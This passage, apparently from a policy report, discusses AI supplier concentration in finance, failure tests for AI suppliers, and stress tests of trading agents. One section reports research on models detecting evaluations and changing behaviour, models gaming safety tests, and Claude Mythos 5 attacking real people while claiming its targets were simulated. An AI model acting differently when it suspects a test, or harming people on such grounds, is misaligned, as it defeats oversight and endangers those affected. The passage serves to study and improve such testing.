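| Clouds | 70%, 30% | 0.58 | 1.7 |

A purchasing department working from its contracts would report only the first row. Counting functions also gives an internal help desk the same weight as bond trading. If the six functions on model X handled 90% of the money at stake, and those on models Y and Z handled 5% each, the index by model would be about 0.82.

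National figures have the same limitation. In the 2024 UK survey, the three largest providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers, according to the law firm CMS's *BoE/FCA*. Models look much less concentrated than cloud services, but firms could report only the model providers they knew about. Kohli puts the index for consumer chatbots at 0.66, but says the true figure is probably higher because several chatbots run on the same underlying models. For businesses' spending on access to models, Kohli's figure is about 0.28.

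Even with a complete trace, the index can understate concentration because it treats rival models as entirely different when they may make the same mistakes. Kohli corrects for this with an effective concentration, C = ρ + (1−ρ)H, where H is the Herfindahl index and ρ is the correlation between models from different providers. If the bank spread its functions evenly over five models, H would be 0.2, equivalent to five providers. With a ρ of 0.48, which Kohli takes from the experiment by Ross and colleagues, C would be 0.58, equivalent to only 1.7 providers.

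The Herfindahl index also failed to predict market-wide selling in Kohli's simulations. Kohli generated 240 markets with randomly chosen features, measured each for two and a half years, and tried to forecast the worst falls that agents would cause in the next two and a half. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. On the 80 markets held back for testing, the index had an R² of −0.01, while a measure based on the agents' combined orders, market volatility and price impact had an R² of 0.56. But no provider failed in those markets, and the index is still worth calculating to estimate how many functions would go down together if one did.

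### Four tests of a supplier

Once the bank knows which suppliers support its most important functions, it can test what happens when those suppliers fail. It should decide what counts as a pass before the test, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

#### Provider outage

Staff first cut the connection to the model completely, then restore it and slow the model's replies from one second to thirty. Slow replies can be harder to handle than a complete outage, because the software may keep waiting when it should switch to the fallback. The team measures how long people take to notice, how long the fallback takes to start working, and how much business the bank loses in the meantime.

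Suppose the bond desk's system answers 400 price requests an hour and traders can answer 60 by hand. A three-hour outage would leave 1,020 of 1,200 requests, or 85%, unanswered. The bank fails the test if the disruption exceeds the most it has decided it can tolerate, a limit that UK rules already require for important services. It also fails if the fallback needs the same provider. Banks would need a sector-wide exercise, rather than individual tests, to find out whether a second provider could cope if all the first one's clients switched to it on the same morning.

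#### Silent model update

Here the service keeps running, but the supplier has replaced the model with a new version, and the bank learns of it late or not at all. Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented an early case in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. In finance, 凤凰网 points out, a faulty update from one vendor could make several institutions' trading systems miscalculate risk at the same time.

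The bank keeps 1,000 past news stories for this test. The test team switches the model version without telling the people who monitor the tool, then runs the stories through the new version. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the team also runs the stories through the old version twice to measure this variation. If 2% of decisions differ between those two runs and 9% differ after the switch, the update caused most of the change.

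The direction of the changes also matters. Among 90 changed decisions, 45 new sales and 45 cancelled ones would roughly offset each other, whereas 85 new sales could push every client of that supplier the same way. The bank fails the test if the changes exceed its limit, if they are heavily skewed in one direction, or if the monitors fail to detect them. Staying on a fixed version only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old versions and all the clients still using one must then switch by the same date.

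#### Corrupted output

An outage at a provider is obvious, but wrong answers in the right format may go unnoticed for hours. To test for this, the test team connects the bank's system to a simulated market and inserts a small program between the system and the provider's model. The program might double every estimated probability of default, repeat yesterday's answers, or change "no action" to "sell".

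The team measures how many decisions change, how much the system sells, and how long it takes a limit or a person to stop it. If the system sells £2 million of bonds every five minutes and the first alarm comes after 40 minutes, the bank has sold £16 million on a false signal, which fails the test if the limit is £10 million.

In the example with two vendors, the team has to corrupt both tools in the same way. If it corrupted only the news tool, the risk tool would disagree and somebody would investigate. The bank would then be relying on a check that would disappear if model X really failed.

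#### Replacement by a second provider

In this test, the bank moves a function to another provider for several days. It measures how long the switch takes, how much of the normal volume the new provider handles, and how many decisions change. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so a switch planned for an afternoon could take weeks. The bank fails if the switch exceeds its time limit, if the new provider handles less than the minimum volume, or if both providers depend on the same cloud region or news feed.

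It should also compare the two models' mistakes. Suppose that on 1,000 past cases with known answers, the first model is wrong on 60 and the second on 50. If the mistakes were unrelated, both models would be wrong on about three cases. If both are wrong on 30, the correlation between their errors is about 0.5, and the replacement would repeat half of the first model's mistakes. The replacement would keep the function running through an outage but would only partly protect against a misreading of the news.

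#### Help from suppliers and industry

Some of these tests need the supplier's cooperation because a bank usually cannot change the model version inside another company's product. That may be one reason why 54% of respondents to the UK survey had trouble applying model-risk principles to vendors' models, which Wraight reports as the most common governance difficulty. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) describes an industry taskforce that has published two severe but plausible scenarios of attackers using new AI technologies, as well as an agreed way to divide security duties between AI suppliers and financial firms.

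### Whether more providers would make the market safer

Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers also shows how far one provider's failure might spread. Kohli gave all the agents that used one provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days, then compared prices with those in an identical market without the false view. The largest fall was 105 basis points (1.05%) when the provider served 80% of the agents, 67 when it served 40% and 19 when it served 10%.

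The market's fall shrinks more slowly than the provider's share. Halving the share from 80% to 40% reduced the fall by just over a third, because in Kohli's model a small sale moves the price more per pound sold than a large one. Diversification did not help when the false view reached every provider at once. The market fell by 122 basis points at today's concentration and 128 with ten equal providers.

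If each of ten providers were as likely to fail as a single dominant one, the market would have ten falls of 19 basis points where a market with the dominant provider would have one of 105. Ten providers would probably still be better, since investors can absorb ten small, separate falls more easily than one large one. This benefit depends on the providers failing separately, and ten that all ran on one cloud could fail together.

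Nagaraj and Lee argue that the only way to reduce the risk from a shared foundation model is to limit in advance how much firms depend on any one model. In their theory, a bad update or a poisoned component affects all the model's users at once, and monitoring detects the harm too late to reverse it. The case for limits is stronger if one attack can reach all of a model's users without extra effort, because each new user then makes the model a more attractive target. Firms also have too little incentive to solve the problem themselves, because each pays for its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to others.

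Kohli doubts that spreading firms over more providers would prevent market-wide selling, because automatic risk rules cause most of it. In the simulation, tail liquidation is the rare market-wide fall that the agents themselves cause. Moving from today's concentration to ten equal providers changed it by 0.2%, plus or minus 5%, and three equal providers made no detectable difference either. When agents held stronger views, ten providers reduced crowding in individual shares by only about 5%.

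These findings are about different harms. Nagaraj and Lee worry about a fault in a shared model, and Kohli's provider shock supports that concern, because the damage was much smaller when fewer agents used the faulty provider. Kohli's doubts are about selling in markets where every provider works as intended. Limiting reliance on common providers could therefore be worthwhile to protect against failures and attacks, even if it did nothing about ordinary waves of selling.

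Both arguments also depend on strong assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee's strongest result applies when no review can intercept an irreversible action. This fits a payment that has already left the bank better than a share trade, which an exchange can sometimes cancel. In Kohli's model, an account's risk rule is unrelated to its model provider, so adding providers could not have made the rules more varied. Real vendors may sell the two as one product, in which case more vendors might vary both. If Kohli is right about where market-wide selling comes from, banks need to trace their risk software as carefully as their models.

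### What the EU and UK regimes let authorities see

A bank can trace only its own suppliers, but authorities can combine information from many firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Firms record each provider and the functions it supports. For critical functions, they also record how easily they could replace the provider and which subcontractors the functions depend on, numbered by their place in the supply chain. Firms identify companies by standard codes, so supervisors can match the registers and might discover that hundreds of banks depend on a company that few of them have a contract with.

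The register is based on contracts, which leaves gaps in its coverage of AI. The EU's standard list of service types has entries for data, software licences and three kinds of cloud service, but none for foundation models. Firms also do not have to record a model's version. A vendor that downloads an openly published model and runs it on its own machines may have no service contract with the developer, so the developer need not appear in the register. In the example with two vendors, supervisors might find the subcontractor that adapted model X for vendor B without learning that the model was X.

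DORA also gives EU authorities direct oversight of the most important providers. Their first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP, as well as the data suppliers Bloomberg and LSEG Data and Risk. The authorities can demand information from these companies, inspect them and impose penalties if they refuse to cooperate.

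The UK oversees some providers directly. The Treasury designates critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, under criteria in section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (HM Treasury, 2024). Designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and client firms informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Regulators can therefore learn of weaknesses that no single client would find. Banks and other regulated firms are still responsible for checking their own suppliers and making contingency plans.

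The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Many institutions use BlackRock's Aladdin platform to measure and manage risk, and Kohli's results suggest that this layer deserves the most attention.

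Neither the EU's first list nor the nine UK designations include a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do sell access to foundation models through their clouds, but UK oversight covers only specific systemic services. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In an April reply to the committee, Breeden confirmed an AI provider could qualify if failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability.

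Designating AI developers would help regulators prepare for outages more than for shared mistakes, because the UK regime oversees only the resilience of a provider's services. Model X could run all year without interruption and still give both of the bank's tools the same wrong reading of the retailer's accounts.

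## Stress testing one institution's AI systems

To catch a misreading of that kind, a firm has to watch how its AI systems behave in a simulated falling market. The test should cover the whole deployed system: the model, its instructions, the data and tools it can reach, its limits, the people it alerts and the fallback. Testing the model alone would miss problems caused by the other parts. For instance, changing the instructions was enough to make Hansen and Lee's models herd.

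### From a frozen version to a scored run

The testers start by copying the system exactly as it runs and recording the version of every part, including the wording of the instructions. If the supplier cannot keep the model unchanged during the test, the testers run a short reference set at the start and end to detect any change.

They then connect the copy to a simulated market in which its own orders move the price. If an agent sells £200 million of bonds in a test that only replays past prices, the next price is the same as if it had done nothing, so the test would never reveal an agent that drives down the price it reacts to.

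As with the supplier tests, the testers set the pass marks in advance. They run each scenario many times to capture the variation in the model's choices, and log what the system saw, every tool it used, every alert and every order, including orders that a limit rejected. If an agent tries to sell everything and a limit stops it, the agent has failed, even though the system as a whole worked. Running the scenarios again with the limits switched off shows how far the agent would have gone.

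Where possible, an ordinary program should score the runs from the order log. A second language model could score them faster, but it may share the agent's errors. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which the models agreed on roughly 60% of wrong answers.

Testers should retest the agent after any change to its model, instructions, tools, data or limits. A few scenarios may be enough for a reworded instruction, but a new model version needs the full set. The testers should also hide some scenarios from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the instructions until the agent passed the ones they knew.

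### Choosing the scenarios

| Scenario | What the testers do | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed crisis | Feed in real prices and news at the minute they appeared | Keeps to its limits and sells no more than it needs to |
| Invented crisis | Write a new crisis with its own causes, issuers and official response | Behaves about as well as in the replay |
| Missing or delayed prices | Freeze the price feed for 20 minutes, or remove it | Stops trading on old prices and calls a person |
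| False but unanimous commentary | Add eight news items that agree with one another and contradict the other data | Seeks an independent source before trading |
| Sudden loss of liquidity | Cut dealers' bids to a tenth of their normal size, then withdraw them | Slows its sales or borrows against the bonds |
| Other firms selling at once | Multiply the price impact of the system's own orders by ten, as though nine other firms ran the same system | Sells less as selling becomes more expensive |

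The false commentary comes from the experiment by Ross and colleagues. To make it more like a real rumour, the testers can make two of the eight items disagree, or add a denial after ten minutes, and find the point at which the agent stops following the crowd. They should also combine scenarios, since dealers tend to withdraw at the same time as data feeds slow down.

Multiplying the agent's own orders only roughly simulates the rest of the market, because it assumes other firms' systems are exact copies of the agent. But it does test for the weakness of portfolio insurance.

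### Why a famous crisis may test memory

In September 2022, UK government bond prices collapsed as pension funds sold bonds to raise cash. Prices rebounded after the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds on the 28th. A trader on the 27th did not know this would happen, but a language model trained since then may have the rescue in its training data. If an agent holds its bonds through a replay of the 27th, its decision may reflect either a sound assessment of the risk or recall of the rescue.

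Language models remember market data of this kind. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes work in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for specific past values of economic and financial series. The model often recalled values almost exactly if they came from before its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Neither hiding details nor telling the model to ignore later knowledge prevented this. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, models could recall index levels, returns and economic statistics from before the cutoff but none from after it.

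The same survey reports that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents (their return per unit of risk) fell by 51% to 62% once testing moved past the cutoff. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that market conditions also differed in the later period, so a drop alone does not prove memorisation. Memory also does not always help. In another study in the survey, a model earned better returns before the cutoff when researchers removed company names from the headlines, because its general knowledge of the companies had distracted it more than its knowledge of later events had helped.

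Removing names and dates is a common remedy, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes research that "blindfolds" models in this way. The remaining data can still reveal the period. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), a model that saw only undated information estimated the level of the University of Michigan's consumer index to within 2.2 points on average. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) locates this kind of memory in the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which cleaning the inputs does not change.

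However, a model can have memorised the outcome without using it. In the consumer-confidence study, researchers checked whether errors in the model's memory carried over into their system's forecasts, and found no sign that they did. A bank could adapt this check by asking its agent's model about a past crisis, noting which details it gets wrong, and testing whether the agent trades as if those errors were true.

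Such a quiz needs a fair baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked about economic growth. Models trained only on earlier text, which could not have contained the answers, still scored up to 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. They did this by drawing on general associations with dates and eras. Most modern models recalled years of strong growth better than these baseline models. A low score would not have ruled out memorisation, because a differently worded question might have drawn out the answer.

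Invented crises and real ones with a new ending avoid most of these problems. For example, testers can replay September 2022 up to the 27th and then leave out the Bank of England's purchases. An agent that starts buying on the 28th without any news to justify it is probably relying on memory.

A crisis that happened after the model's training is also a fair test, but the supplier's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to which crises qualify. *FinCosmos* (2026) notes that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the reported one. The next version's training data may include a crisis that the current version's did not, so the firm has to check again after every update. Invented crises should stay private because a published scenario can end up in the training data.

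### What to measure

The simplest measure is the share of runs in which the agent breaches a limit, whether or not other software blocks the order.

The amount the agent sells per unit of price fall shows how strongly it reacts to the market. The testers run the scenario once with the fall and once with flat prices, and compare the sales. If an agent with £1 billion of bonds sells £120 million when prices fall 4%, and £40 million when they stay flat, the fall caused £80 million of sales. That is 8% of the holding, or 2% for each 1% fall, which matches the portfolio insurer's reaction. This rate is also one of the three parts of loop gain, so an authority could use it to estimate the effect of many such agents.

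Testers should report how much an agent's sales vary between repeated runs, because an average can hide a few extreme runs and the firm gets only one run in a real crisis. Wide variation makes the agent hard to predict, but consistency is reassuring only if the action is right, since an agent that makes the same mistake every time will probably make it at other firms too.

Correct escalation means calling a person when the rules require it, and early enough for them to act. Testers also need to count needless calls on ordinary days. An agent that always asked for help would pass every stress scenario, but staff would soon approve its requests without reading them.

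Finally, the testers estimate the agent's residual correlation with other widely used models by running those models in the same system. They should vary the starting holdings, because in the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, agents started with identical portfolios and reached cash or holding limits at similar moments, which made them act alike whatever model they used. The testers also need many scenarios, since even with the 64 that Ross and colleagues used, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.66.

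A single firm can do little about a high residual correlation except change its model or instructions, but it can use the result to decide how much simultaneous selling to include in its own scenarios.

### A treasury agent with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. A bank's treasury agent manages £1 billion of government bonds, which the bank keeps to meet sudden withdrawals. It reads price and news feeds and a forecast of the day's payments, and it can sell bonds or borrow against them. It may sell up to £50 million in one order and £200 million in a day, and separate software enforces both limits. It must call a treasurer if prices are more than five minutes old, if its sources conflict or if it predicts a cash shortfall. The fallback borrows overnight against the bonds and sells nothing.

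Each scenario gives the agent at least one reason to call the treasurer. The testers run each scenario 50 times, and each run covers one stressed day.

| Scenario | Runs with a breach | Median extra sales per 1% price fall | Range covering 90% of runs | Runs with correct escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of September 2022 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.2–0.5% | 50 |
| Invented crisis | 0 | 0.9% | 0.2–2.4% | 46 |
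| Delayed prices | 0 | 1.1% | 0.3–2.6% | 29 |
| False commentary | 0 | 2.0% | 1.7–2.2% | 12 |
| Loss of liquidity | 0 | 0.6% | 0.1–1.5% | 41 |
| Other firms selling | 0 | 1.4% | 0.5–2.3% | 38 |

The agent committed no breaches, but the other columns show a serious weakness that a report covering only breaches would miss. Under false commentary, the agent sold heavily in nearly every run and called the treasurer in only 12 out of 50, although its sources plainly conflicted. With a 4% fall in prices, the median run had £80 million of extra sales, well within the daily limit. The agent looked best in the replay, where memory may have helped it.

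#### How little zero failures prove

The perfect record on breaches is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The bound is 1% for all 300 clean runs and 6% for the 50 runs of any single scenario. An agent that breaches its limits on one stressed day in 100 would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 300. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean runs.

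Even the 1% is optimistic, because the formula treats every run as an independent sample of the crises the agent might face. Fifty runs of the same scenario mostly sample the model's randomness. If the agent had done the same thing in all 50 runs of each scenario, the testers would have learned about only six situations. Six clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% (by the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for such a small sample). The testers would learn more from 300 different scenarios, with a few repeated to measure the variation.

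A low failure rate at one bank is also weak evidence about how many banks' agents would fail together. Suppose 20 banks each have an agent that fails on 1% of stressed days. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more agents fail on the same day is roughly one in 700,000. If all 20 agents have the same fault, the chance could be as high as one in 100, and each bank's own test would look the same in both cases.

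### When a model suspects a test

The main objection to these tests is that an agent may behave differently if its model detects that the market is simulated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than anticipated. In one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

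A model can consider this possibility and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% does not measure how much the test distorted its behaviour. Anthropic's own audits, which used tools that read the model's internal activity, provide some evidence of that distortion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audits found awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the behaviour changed, and notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A tester who searches the agent's written reasoning for the word "test" could therefore miss many cases.

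*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), describes an experiment that put models in a setting that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the setting was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%, but for the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single setting and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

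Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' performance in safety tests with their performance in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose did, and the effect of a correct purpose was opposite to that of a wrong one. If this carries over to finance, a treasury agent that sees eight alarming news stories may guess that the test is about panic selling and keep its bonds. If it guesses instead that the test is about raising cash quickly, it may sell more than it would in reality.

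Switching to a different supplier is unlikely to solve the problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their awareness rose from almost nothing to near the level of US models within a few months.

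#### Shadow running and other remedies

In shadow running, the agent receives live prices and news and produces orders as usual, but a gate records them and stops them from reaching the market. Live data also removes the memory problem, because nobody has yet written about what happens next. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) makes the same point about live trading contests, which "avoid the past altogether".

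Shadow running cannot measure the agent's effect on the market, because the blocked orders do not move prices. The testers also have to invent a result for each order, or the agent may detect that its trades never go through. Most live days are calm. If five of the year's 250 trading days are stressful, a three-month shadow run would include about one.

Shadow runs and simulations therefore work better together. Testers can compare the agent's behaviour in shadow runs with its behaviour in simulations of ordinary days. If the two match, its behaviour in simulated crises becomes somewhat more believable. Testers can also start with a live feed and change the prices from a chosen minute onwards, which gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than a wholly invented market would.

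Another way to make tests look real is to build them from real requests. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes OpenAI's "deployment simulation", which samples conversations from a released model and gives them to an unreleased one. A bank could do the same with its own logs. It could also measure how easily the model recognises its tests by mixing test records with real ones and asking the model to sort them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines models' ability to tell tests from real use.

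The testers can also measure the effect directly by running the same scenario three times, once without mentioning a test, once stating the test's true purpose and once stating a false purpose. If the results differ widely, they should put less weight on the original result.

Bad behaviour should count as a failure even if the agent reasoned that the market was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a cybersecurity test, and in replications it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. A treasury agent could similarly dismiss a real crash as an exercise.

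### What US and UK model-risk rules require

Banks already have to manage the risk that their models are wrong, but the US guidance on how to do so no longer extends to AI agents. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which released it through the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance still applies to other AI models, so it covers a conventional machine-learning model that forecasts bond prices but not the treasury agent that acts on its forecasts.

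SR 26-2 is also not binding, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. A commentator in American Banker complained that the guidance left bankers to work out the controls on AI agents for themselves. More guidance may follow. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published in July by the consultancy CRA, reports that the regulators planned to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI.

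A bank can still voluntarily apply the guidance's principles to an agent. These principles include independent challenge by experts, testing on data from outside the development period, comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring after release. They also apply to vendors' models, even when the vendor withholds the code. Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. This is close to residual correlation, but it covers only the models inside one bank, not similar models at its competitors.

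The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has since May 2024 applied Supervisory Statement 1/23 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The statement does not exclude generative AI or agents, and its definition of a model covers systems with qualitative outputs, such as a recommendation to sell. The Bank of England discussed AI with banks and insurers at three roundtables in late 2025. Several participants called the statement pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. In November 2025, the PRA published its observations on how firms were applying the statement to AI.

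Participants were less confident about their own methods. Several said that traditional validation, which tries to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. They wanted more testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems, which is the approach used in a full stress test.

Nagaraj and Lee have tried to extend model-risk management to agents by adapting the formula banks use for expected loan losses. They calculate an agent's expected harm as the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and reach. If the treasury agent's breach rate is at its 1% upper bound, a breach takes the day's sales to £400 million, double the permitted amount, and those sales lose 3%, then the expected harm is £120,000 per stressed day. However, the loss on the day of a breach would be £12 million. Banks hold capital against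 loan losses, but Nagaraj and Lee see no equivalent for agents and would instead restrict what an agent can do. A clean test record is therefore not enough to justify giving an agent the power to make an irreversible mistake.

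## Stress testing many institutions together

A bank that tests its own treasury agent has to guess how other institutions would act in the same crisis, and it will often assume that one of them has spare cash. An authority can check this assumption by giving many firms the same crisis scenario and comparing their plans. It can then update the scenario to show how the combined plans would change the market, and ask the firms to respond again.

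### Why every firm can pass while the group fails

Suppose that four funds each hold £50 million of corporate bonds and would each need £40 million in cash during a crisis. Each fund tests itself against a 5% fall in bond prices. It passes because it would have to sell only about £42 million of its bonds, valued at the price before the fall, but it expects the other three funds to buy them.

In the first round, an authority collects the plans and adds them up. The funds want to sell £168 million of bonds, and none plans to buy any. Dealers would buy £60 million. The authority estimates that prices would have to fall by 25% before outside investors bought the rest.

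In the second round, the authority gives the funds the new price. Each fund's whole holding now raises only £37.5 million, so each fund sells everything and is still £2.5 million short. All four fail, although the original shock is the same and the first-round calculations were correct. A second round can also improve the result. An insurer with no interest in the bonds at a 5% discount might buy them at 25%, and the authority would find this out only by asking again.

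### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

The Bank of England launched the world's first exercise of this kind, the system-wide exploratory scenario, in June 2023. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. In its final report, the Bank of England (2024) estimated that these firms accounted for over 60% of trading in UK government bonds (gilts).

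The hypothetical crisis began with a geopolitical shock and lasted ten business days. Gilt yields rose by 115 basis points (1.15 percentage points), the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 130 basis points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The Bank gave the firms a day-by-day account of events and paths for around 40 market variables.

In the first round, investors modelled their daily losses and explained how they would respond, while banks described how they would trade and lend. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to cover firms outside the exercise, and looked for incompatible plans. In the second round, it used those answers to make the credit shock larger and borrowing harder, then asked the firms what they would change.

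One mismatch closely resembled the four funds' mistake. Many investors expected to raise extra cash in the repo market by borrowing against their bonds. The banks could have lent it, but most would not have done so at the start of the crisis, and some would not even have renewed existing loans.

Investors other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for cash or collateral to cover losses. They met most of these by handing over securities. The gilt market coped, partly because pension schemes' leveraged funds had built up larger buffers after the 2022 crisis. However, further sales would soon have exceeded what banks were willing to buy.

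The corporate bond market did much worse. Sellers arrived faster than buyers, and the market made what the Bank called a "jump to illiquidity". Some of the sellers were pension schemes raising cash for their leveraged gilt funds, which wanted to rebuild their margin above the regulatory buffers. A safeguard for the gilt market therefore added to the selling of corporate bonds. The six bond funds in the earlier example would be selling into the same kind of market, which became illiquid in the exercise without AI contributing.

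The results also depended on when the Bank took its snapshot of firms' positions. On 31 October 2023, hedge funds lent more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By late 2024 they were large net borrowers, so a repeat of the exercise might have found more forced selling. The Bank regards the results as better evidence of how firms behave and interact than of how far prices would fall.

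### If agents supplied the answers

Managers supplied the answers in that exercise, and they had far more time to think than they would in a real crisis. If a firm's AI agent makes the trading decisions, the authority could test the agent itself in the scenario.

The most useful change would be to run more rounds. Managers can reasonably answer two or three, but agents could answer hundreds. A short exercise misses more of the eventual fall when the loop gain is higher, which is when markets are most dangerous. At a loop gain of 0.5, an initial fall of 1% eventually becomes 2%, and two rounds would show 1.75%. At 0.8, the fall eventually reaches 5%, but two rounds would show only 2.44%, and ten would show about 4.6%.

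The authority could also run the same simulated day many times and see how often the agents of different firms all sell together. It could then change one component, such as the foundation model or the news feed, and run the day again. It couldn't do this with human managers, because they remember their previous answers and can't swap out the way they interpret news.

Testing the agents would still give an incomplete picture. The repo mismatch came from banks' reluctance to lend, and a test made up only of trading agents would have missed it. Managers may also overrule an agent in a crisis, or a firm may change its model a month after the exercise. The agent might also recognise the scenario as a test. The authority would probably need both the agents' orders and the managers' account of when they would intervene.

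Breeden has argued that AI makes multi-round simulations more important and should transform how central banks run them. She raised the possibility of a "digital twin" of the financial system, a computer model in which an authority could simulate how market participants interact.

### Project Logos

Central banks are starting much smaller with *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, is building it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

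The simulation will compare asset managers that follow fixed rules with ones that use a language model to decide how to divide their money between investments. The researchers will study how the language-model agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time. BIS also aims to find out what drives correlated behaviour, whether it amplifies stress, and which interventions change it. Breeden has suggested one intervention, which is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. For example, an agent's instructions could penalise it for selling when few buyers are left.

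BIS has published these aims but no results on herding, so Project Logos cannot yet settle the disagreement between earlier experiments. The comparison with rule-based managers should help by showing how much of the herding comes from the language models, since simple rules can also cause herding, as portfolio insurance did.

To find the cause, the researchers would also have to vary the model and the information separately. If agents herd when they read the same news and stop when they read different news, whether or not they share a model, then buying models from more suppliers would do little to reduce herding. Ross and colleagues' results point in that direction. A simulation of portfolio managers would also need realistic dealers, because the banks' limited capacity to buy helped cause the jump to illiquidity in the Bank of England's exercise.

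### How far a simulation can stand in for a market

Simulated agents are a poor substitute for human traders. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* advises against using markets of language models to mimic human data or to pilot experiments on people. This matters less when studying how AI agents behave, but real markets will contain both agents and people for some time. A simulation of agents alone leaves out the people who might buy when the agents sell, or panic at the selling.

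The number of agents can also matter. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reported an experiment in which language-model agents met in random pairs, each chose a word from a shared list, and earned a reward if their choices matched. Agents saw only their own recent meetings and had no information that they belonged to a group. Some groups of agents with no individual preference reliably came to favour one word, and other groups settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured.

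Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became almost certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A simulation with 50 agents could therefore show disagreement even though a market with 10,000 would converge. The game rewarded agents for matching each other, which ordinary trading usually does not do. It is more like a run on a fund, where investors do better by leaving if they expect others to leave.

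In Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers, whose agents follow written rules, the number of agents hardly affected tail liquidation, the rare market-wide fall that the agents cause. It was 1.89% with 1,500 agents and 1.93% with 6,000. The assumed effect of a trade on the price mattered far more. Tail liquidation was 0.93% when Kohli halved that effect and 3.09% when Kohli raised it by half.

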